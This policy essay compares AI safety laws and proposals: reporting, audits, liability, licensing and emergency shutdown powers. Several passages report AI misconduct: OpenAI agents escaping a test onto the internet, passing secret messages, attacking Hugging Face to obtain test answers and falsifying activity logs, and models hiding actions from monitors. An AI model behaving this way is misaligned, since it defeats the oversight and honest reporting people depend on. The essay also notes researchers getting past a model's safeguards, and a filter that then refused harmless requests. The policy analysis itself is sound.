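New York kept one advantage over California, which is that its new office has broad power to make rules and can add reporting requirements without another vote in the legislature, so the law could become stricter over time. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate in the state without registering, though New York's fine for not registering is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fee.

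The weak point in all three laws is that each company writes the standard by which the state will judge it. A company can be fined for breaking a demanding promise, so its lawyers will presumably advise it to promise little. Because companies must publish and explain changes, the public can at least see when one weakens its commitments.

### What SB 53 cost, and its first test

SB 53 passed a year after Newsom vetoed its more demanding predecessor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes the bill's sponsors made to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun only in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incidents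 to those that cause actual harm.

Anthropic supported the bill, along with unions, civil society organisations and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless it was amended further. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had worked on the bill, for all his documents about it (The New Republic, *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*). The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, favours the result because it relies on disclosure rather than approval before release.

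Compliance costs the largest companies little, since most already published frameworks voluntarily. After SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat it as compliant because it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The main change for these companies is that they would now break the law if they stopped publishing frameworks or ignored what they had published.

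The first dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied. No outsider could settle the question from public documents, and only the attorney general could take it to court.

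The summer's hack of Hugging Face was a harder case for SB 53's reporting requirement. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during an internal test and left one another secret messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. On 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

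The statute recognises four kinds of critical incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which the hack caused. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking, so a stricter official could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state would then have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk, relying on what OpenAI chose to disclose because it had no power to inspect the company.

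The harm requirement in SB 53 thus mattered within a year. It probably looked like a modest concession in September 2025, when no model had done anything comparable. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June 2026 federal draft had no such requirement, although the draft left out deception. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened, so sponsors may be able to recover some of what they gave up. A campaign negotiating a federal bill should accept a smaller fine before it accepts a definition that leaves out near misses.

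### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Critics of reporting laws argue that disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to check or act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

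The usual reply is that officials need information before they can write stronger rules that work well. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the dilemma that rules written too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and the report treats it as a first step.

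The longest experience with a law of this kind comes from pollution. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a smaller leak the next summer at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 to hospital. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory as part of a law renewing the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Manufacturing plants above a certain size had to report each year how many pounds of some 300 listed chemicals they released into the air, water and land, but the law didn't require them to release less.

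Many companies did report releasing less. In 1988, as the first reports came due, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent within about four years. By the late 1990s, total reported releases of the original chemicals had fallen by nearly half. The economist James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that when the government published the first figures in 1989, the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries.

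Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was due to disclosure. Nobody had collected comparable figures before 1987, so they can't tell whether releases were already declining. Releases may also have fallen because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, an international treaty phased out some of the listed chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a separate voluntary programme to reduce 17 of them. Companies also estimated most of the figures they reported. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the air. Bennear (2008) calculated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold and no longer had to file.

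Disclosure probably did reduce pollution, though by less than the reports suggest. It may have even less effect on AI companies. Journalists could rank the worst polluters in each state because every plant reported in pounds, but nobody can rank safety frameworks that way because each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe any. A federal law that required results from the same few tests would be much closer to the pollution inventory. Bennear's finding also raises a concern about compute thresholds, since a developer near the threshold could stay under it without making its model any safer.

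The inventory is better evidence that information helps produce stronger rules than that information is enough by itself. The first reports showed that industry was putting about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and members of Congress used the figures when they argued for the 1990 law, which imposed binding limits. The law had other causes, including a new president who wanted it, but it took only about four years to get from disclosure to binding rules.

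The value of California's reporting requirement depends on what reaches lawmakers. The public can't request the incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary with names removed, and it may also share individual reports with lawmakers. If the office applies the same definition to the year's other incidents as it did to the Hugging Face incident, the first summary could list few or none for 2026. Legislators who relied on it alone would be badly misled.

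### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They have complete access to the model, the staff who built it, and months before release to fix what they find. But they decide which tests to run, what counts as a dangerous result and how much to publish. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. Tests by developers or outsiders can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none. Some models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

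Private outsiders can correct for a company's optimism only if they control what they examine. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it handled the incident, so the public learned a great deal about the agents from their report but little about the company.

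Illinois is the first state to limit companies' control over the scope of outside checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them demonstrate that it works.

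That description is slightly generous, since the auditor need not test the model, and a company with a weak framework could pass. The federal draft of June 2026 went further, requiring auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. But the standards auditors could use to judge adequacy in this field are still immature.

In Illinois, the developer also chooses and pays its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a trial that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors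 were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. A bill could adopt this arrangement for AI at little cost to the companies. The federal proposals would license auditors, which screens out incompetent ones but leaves competent ones with the same reason to please the client.

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their income, and they can run the same test on every company's models. They can also use classified knowledge of weapons to help judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work. In the United States, they see only what companies submit, under agreements that either side can presumably end. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint experts to do so.

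Outside testing has taken campaigns much more political capital than disclosure. Industry opposition led to its removal from the New York and California bills, and the Trump administration strongly opposed Illinois's law, which passed with a delay of about eighteen months before the first audits. In Europe, industry argued that the Code of Practice went beyond the AI Act by calling for external evaluators, according to CSIS. The final code lets a company do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company can't find qualified experts.

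Independent audits seem to have become politically easier to win during 2026. The September accord between Trump and the leading companies includes them, and California has adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Companies still have reason to resist audits that are compulsory, judge adequacy and have public results. Illinois's first audits are due before California must open its register of auditors in 2029, so the first auditors may themselves face little outside scrutiny.

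### Paying for the testers

More money and staff for CAISI is a separate demand, and probably the one on the list that needs the least political capital. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in its 2024 spending law, about a fifth of what the two rival AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 primaries. Britain started its equivalent with £100 million. A larger CAISI budget doesn't require companies to change anything, and developers that already submit models benefit from faster and better tests. The opposition comes mostly from people who want less government spending overall and from supporters of other programmes competing for the same money. Trump's 2026 budget request proposed a large cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

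Hiring evaluators may be harder than funding them, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can earn far more by building one. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, while another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. A useful request would therefore include both a larger budget and permission to pay above normal federal salaries.

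New York and Illinois avoid the annual budget fight by charging each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. Since 1992, Congress has similarly let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees that pay for reviewers. Fees would protect CAISI from a hostile spending committee, though critics of the drug fees worry that an agency becomes too attentive to the companies that fund it. Fees would also need a new statute, so a campaign could ask for an ordinary appropriation this year and propose fees in the larger bill.

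Extra money for CAISI would make the other measures in this section more useful, since somebody has to read the reports, question an auditor's methods and notice when two companies describe the same failure differently. Money alone would do less, because CAISI would still depend on companies to volunteer their models, and the president would still set its priorities. The reporting duties in a federal bill would give CAISI's staff reports to compare.

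None of these measures would stop a company from releasing a model the day after a problem is found. If a developer's own test finds a dangerous ability, the developer decides what its framework requires. If an Illinois auditor finds a serious failure, the company must publish the finding, and the attorney general may seek a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. If CAISI finds a problem, it can warn the company and the White House.

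## Liability, licensing and the power to stop

Liability, licensing and emergency authority would change a company's decision to release a risky model. Liability could add a damages award many times larger than any reporting fine, licensing would hand the decision to a regulator, and emergency authority would let an official reverse it. A campaign needs more goodwill and floor time to pass these measures than to pass reporting requirements, because they threaten a company's products as well as adding to its paperwork.

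### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and her family sues the developer. The kind of liability that applies determines what the family must prove.

Under negligence, the family must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a safety test that its competitors run, and that the patient would otherwise have lived. Product liability concerns the model more than the company's conduct, so the family would have to show that the model was defective, for instance because the developer left out stronger safeguards it could have added at reasonable cost. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product or a service, and negligence is the usual standard for services. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI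 over her son's suicide, but this was an early ruling by a single trial judge.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff need only show that the model caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. American courts reserve this rule for defective products and for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain very risky however careful people are. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, argues in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) that building the most advanced models meets this test. It points out that executives of the leading companies have warned of catastrophe, that nobody can fully predict what a new model will do, and that only a handful of firms can afford to train one. A judge might answer that the relevant activity is using the models, which is now extremely common. The group asked Congress to settle the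 matter by applying strict liability to developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. For models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proved that it had been careful.

Even strict liability leaves the family to prove causation, which may be the hardest part. The developer holds the logs that show what its model did. It may blame the firm that built a tool on top of the model, the hospital's poor security, or the criminal, whose deliberate act can break the chain of causation between the developer and the death. After a biological attack, nobody may learn which model helped, if one did. The Future of Life Institute's proposal for joint and several liability would address part of this problem by letting the family recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, leaving the companies to divide the bill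 among themselves.

A catastrophe creates a different problem, because no company can pay for it. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A developer worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. A company that weighs risks only by their cost to itself will therefore take far too many.

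In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a smaller accident reveals that a company ran such a risk, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. In the example, if the release also had a 20 percent chance of causing a minor accident, the court would have to add $40 billion to the damages for that accident to make the company pay the missing $8 billion on average. A judge would have to estimate both probabilities. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a $40 billion award for a minor accident would probably not survive an appeal. Compulsory insurance is a more conventional remedy, but insurers will not write unlimited policies.

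Liability has the practical advantage of needing almost no new bureaucracy, because the courts already exist. Victims' lawyers investigate at their own expense, and during a lawsuit they can force a company to hand over internal documents that the state reporting laws never make public. Congress would not have to find technical staff or vote money each year. But lawsuits take years and begin only after someone has been hurt, so liability prevents harm only to the extent that companies expect to lose in court.

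### Liability bills and a nuclear precedent

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 that dealt mainly with proof. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and denied yielding to American pressure. Some of the proposal's substance survived in the revised Product Liability Directive, a more general law that member states must apply from 9 December 2026. That directive covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. European governments were evidently more willing to update an old consumer law than to pass a new law about AI.

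In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents testified about teenagers who killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective designs and missing warnings. It has not become law, and Durbin, its leading Democrat, retires from the Senate in January. The bill would help with harm to individuals much more than with catastrophes. But it would settle that AI systems are products, which would remove one of the first defences a developer would raise in any lawsuit.

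Industry's main objection to liability is that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Open-ended damages would also fall hardest on small firms, which cannot easily insure themselves, and on developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot supervise how others use them. A computing threshold addresses the concern about small firms but not the one about open models, since the Future of Life Institute would hold developers responsible for failing to take reasonable steps against illegal retraining.

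Some proposals would reduce AI companies' liability. According to R Street, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI, in exchange for published design specifications. It would also override state liability rules. Ordinary injury law already covers AI companies, so advocates who block such a bill keep a useful legal protection without having to pass anything.

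*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a narrower immunity that campaigners could easily overlook. If a licensed verifier wrongly approved a developer's precautions and a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The sponsors may fear that nobody would take the job otherwise. Bullock thinks that in Illinois, where the law gives officials no explicit power to write rules for auditors, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The federal immunity does not cover developers, so they would still have that reason to choose a strict verifier. But verifiers would have much less to fear from victims, and the bill relies mainly on the Commerce Department to discipline them.

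Congress has protected a dangerous new industry from lawsuits before. In 1957 insurers would offer nuclear power plants only $60 million of cover each, and manufacturers would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price–Anderson Act added $500 million of government money and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. A government study that year had put the property damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion, so the cap covered 8 percent of that. Congress intended the arrangement to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in a 2024 spending bill that extended it to 2065.

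Later versions of the law were better for victims. In 1966 Congress required plant operators to give up most legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it began replacing the government's money with a pool to which every reactor operator must contribute after an accident, and which would now provide about $16 billion. AI companies could pay into a similar pool, which would help cover harms too large for one firm to pay for. The history also suggests that a campaign should resist a "temporary" cap on liability, or at least insist on the pool from the start.

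### What a licensing regulator must know

Licensing would work roughly as drug approval does. A developer whose model crosses a threshold applies before release or, in stricter versions, before training, and submits its test results and a description of its safeguards. The regulator checks them, may run its own tests, and then approves the model, approves it with conditions, or refuses. It can withdraw approval later.

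The burden of proof matters more than the paperwork. A licence applicant must show that its model is safe, whereas an official using an emergency power must show that the model is dangerous. Inconclusive evidence therefore keeps a model off the market under licensing but not under an emergency power. Evidence about new models is usually inconclusive, so licensing is the most protective demand and also the one that takes the most political capital to win.

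To justify refusing a licence, a regulator must know what the model can do when a skilled person tries to get around its safeguards, and how much that adds to what people can already do with other models. It also needs a rule for how much added risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act has such a rule for its verifiers, who must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but they cannot stop a release.

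A regulator that lacks this knowledge tends to rely on the company for it. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2017 after leaving much of the review to Boeing employees, and later investigations found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Aviation regulators had been certifying aircraft for about ninety years by then. An AI regulator would start with immature tests, and the companies could outbid it for staff.

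One proposal is to license the verifiers that check AI models instead of the models themselves. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to "regulatory markets," a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic in which government would set the goals and private regulators would compete to meet them. King expects competition to drive out slow and incompetent verifiers, but it could just as easily drive out strict ones unless the Commerce Department watches the verifiers closely.

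### How licensing lost favour

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI rules on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Senators of both parties were receptive, and that September Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that combined licensing by an independent body with a right for victims to sue.

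Critics soon argued that an established company like OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want licences, because it could afford the lawyers and tests when a start-up or a university group might not. Both the left and free-market groups raised this concern about regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator or uses it against competitors. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cites Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who has repeatedly warned that the largest companies may end up shaping federal AI policy.

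Supporters reply that a licence would apply only to firms already spending billions, but whether that is true depends on the threshold. The Future of Life Institute suggested requiring a licence for any model above either 10²⁵ operations or 100 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 and far too weak to threaten anyone, had 175 billion parameters. The group offered these numbers only as examples, but they give opponents of licensing a clear example of a rule that would catch harmless models.

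R Street makes the broader objection that licensing treats innovators as guilty until they prove themselves innocent of hypothetical harms. It does, and we accept this for drugs and airliners because a mistake can kill people before anyone can correct it. The disagreement is about whether frontier models belong in the same category. By May 2025, when Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", most of the senators there thought these models did not, and Altman agreed.

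Licensing survived in a modified form in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the testing bill that Hawley and Blumenthal have since pressed leaders to schedule. According to Biometric Update, the bill would require approval before release from the Energy Department, which has the supercomputers and experience with national security research. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on its test results. The bill would therefore develop some of the knowledge a licensing agency needs before Congress decided whether to create one.

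### Eighteen days in June 2026

The federal government then licensed a frontier model without passing any of these bills. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

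On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everybody. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that a second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and by the next day Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique but also refused harmless requests more often. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described his department's role as a licensing authority would, writing that it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

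The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor. It later tested eight other models, most of them its own older ones, and each could write the same demonstration code. If those tests were sound, the order gave no protection, because other models already posed the same danger. The order also cut off organisations for two weeks that were using Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure.

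Most lawyers who wrote about the order thought its legal basis was at best uncertain. The department relied on its power to inform a company privately that it needs an export licence, a power the department has used fairly regularly for sales of chip technology to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the basis plausible, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But that theory fits a model's weights best, and ordinary users receive only answers to their questions, not the weights.

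Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a "considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release of technology. The law firm Mayer Brown adds that the department had published three opinions that remote use of software is not an export. The House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that its members thought the department lacked that power. One regulation cited in the letter deals with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

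No court resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore try the same thing again, and companies know it. On 26 June another developer limited a new model to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, although no order required it to.

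Stopping a model by export order took hours and no legislative attention, but the order had the same faults as a licence with no published standard. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the department singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defense secretary had publicly celebrated the order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the order an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

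### Designs for an emergency power

The June order changed what campaigns for emergency authority are asking for. Washington already has a power to stop models, but its legality is doubtful and it has few limits, so a statute would restrain the government as well as the companies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any other attempt. That clause gives companies and civil libertarians a reason to support a measure they would normally oppose.

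| | Export order, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that a model reaches foreign military-intelligence users | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | A listed incident that has already occurred |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
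| Duration | Until the department lifts it | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
| First appeal | None set out for the company | Department hearing, decided within 30 days | Request to the secretary within 48 hours, answered within five days |
| Court review | Largely exempt from normal review of agency decisions | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Federal appeals court, on a petition filed within 60 days |

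The triggers differ most. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could act before anyone was hurt, but would have to find a risk of enormous harm. The Act's definition covers help with weapons only if the public could not get the same help elsewhere, so by Anthropic's account the June order would not have met this requirement.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the secretary order a shutdown only after an incident, which is too late, yet its definition of an incident is too easy to meet. Incidents include ten deaths, $100 million of damage, or a model concealing an action from a monitoring system, even if no harm results. Researchers have already seen models conceal actions in tests, and the secretary could order a shutdown the first time one did so in ordinary use. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the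 exclusion covered its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, whereas the FRONTIER Act extends to models that a developer uses only internally.

Both bills leave the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent danger must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to act. An emergency power is of little use if the official who holds it does not want a fight with a major company. The Federal Aviation Administration had the power to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash, in October 2018. That December, its own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency grounded the planes only after a second crash in March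 2019, when most other countries had already done so.

An official can also use the power too readily, and the FRONTIER Act protects companies less than its sponsors suggest. The secretary can impose a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company gets a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, but the secretary may choose the hearing officer. Until there is a final order, a court can suspend the provisional one only if the company raises a constitutional claim. A company could lose its main product for up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic did, without a judge reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would instead make the government persuade a court first. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so this need not be slow, but the government would need its evidence ready.

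Preparing that evidence takes staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists the work the bill gives to a new Commerce Department office, which must license the verifiers, write the rules for their reports, review every incident report and advise the secretary on emergency orders. A larger budget for CAISI would also help.

Some opponents of emergency authority think it would backfire. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the Kill Switch Act as a response to science fiction. A built-in shutdown mechanism would be an attractive target for hackers, and shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies rely on could cause harm. The bill's sponsors anticipated the harm from shutdowns and told the department to consider backup systems and gradual measures, such as slowing a model down.

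Open models are harder to stop, because anyone can keep a copy of published weights and the developer cannot switch it off. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to people who knowingly help the developer evade it, but the order would not reach someone abroad who has already downloaded the weights. Only a check before release can work for open models, which is an argument for licensing. Advocates of open models fear licensing more than any other demand, because a regulator who cannot undo a mistaken release has good reason to refuse permission. They argue that refusing American developers leaves users with foreign open models, which the regulator cannot control.

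### Can liability replace licensing?

Some economists and free-market writers see liability and licensing as substitutes. They argue that if a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it will test its own models, and its insurer will insist on it, so nobody in government has to know which models are safe. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out when this works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability does better when companies know more about the risks than officials do, and regulation does better when companies could not pay for the harm or victims would probably never sue. Shavell also counted administrative costs, which favour liability because courts act only after harm occurs.

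Frontier AI meets the conditions that favor liability and those that favor regulation. Developers know far more than any regulator, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, and the victims of an engineered pandemic might never trace it to a model. This suggests using liability for ordinary harms, such as fraud, bad medical advice and small hacks, and rules or stopping powers for catastrophic ones. A campaign concerned mainly with catastrophe should therefore be wary of a compromise that offers liability in place of prior checks, because liability is weakest against catastrophic harms.

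There is also a good case that liability and licensing need each other. A regulator will miss dangers that a company knows about, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to act on them after it has its licence. Courts judging negligence, in turn, need to know what a careful developer does, and published safety frameworks, audits and licence conditions would show them. The Future of Life Institute asked for both liability and licensing in 2024, along with auditors who could prohibit a release.

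Companies that win a licence will want it to protect them from lawsuits, and American law sometimes allows that. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims that the device was unsafe, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a federally approved drug, because Congress had written no such bar for prescription drugs. Anyone negotiating an AI licensing bill would have to make sure it preserved the right to sue, and would probably have to concede something in return.

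## A method for ranking, worked through with numbers

Most campaigns rank their demands by negotiating a list that every member can sign. The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate's leaders in September 2026 ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their three minimum conditions, on government standards, independent evaluations and stricter state laws, help a senator decide which bills to reject, but not which condition to choose if only one can be won.

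Joint lists also leave out things that some signatories want. Design It For Us, one of the twenty, calls in its petition *Tell Congress* for auditors embedded in AI companies and regulators with authority to block dangerous models. The letter mentions neither. It contains demands that all twenty groups could accept, which may not be the ones any of them thinks would do the most good.

In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The same day, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed. Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million,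 so spending on this scale could worry only a few candidates. Campaigners can hold a new member to a pledge she made before the election, but a general commitment to regulate doesn't settle which measure she should vote for first.

Other groups start from different problems. In May the conservative group Humans First asked for government approval of dangerous models before release (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*), which amounts to licensing. In July the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, asked a House Democratic commission for compulsory bias testing, privacy protections and disparate impact liability, which makes a company liable for a system that harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Some forty groups that joined a statement published by the Economic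 Policy Institute, a think tank close to unions, want Congress to put workers first. Even Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that opposed California's SB 53, has asked the incoming Congress for AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), though presumably milder ones than the September signatories want.

The safety, civil rights and labor lists share one demand, that Congress not override state laws. This fits Leicht's view that the coalition is better at blocking bills than at bargaining over them.

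### What experts and voters favour

A survey of experts looks like a better basis for ranking, because researchers can ask directly what works. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether they agreed that each of 27 measures developers could take would reduce each of four kinds of risk. Sharing incident reports and security information did best, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release got 70 to 86 percent, and outside audits got 62 to 87 percent. Limits set by a third party that would halt development or release, the measure closest to a power to stop a model, got 51 to 78 percent.

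These figures count how many experts think a measure works, not how much risk they think it would remove, so a campaign can't take its priorities directly from them. A mild measure that nearly all the experts trust can score higher than a stronger one they disagree about. The survey also assumed that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which leaves out most of the political difficulty. It covered only developers' own conduct, so it can't be used to choose between audits and liability. Fewer than 8 percent of the experts worked in industry, and the first three authors were at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for some of these measures.

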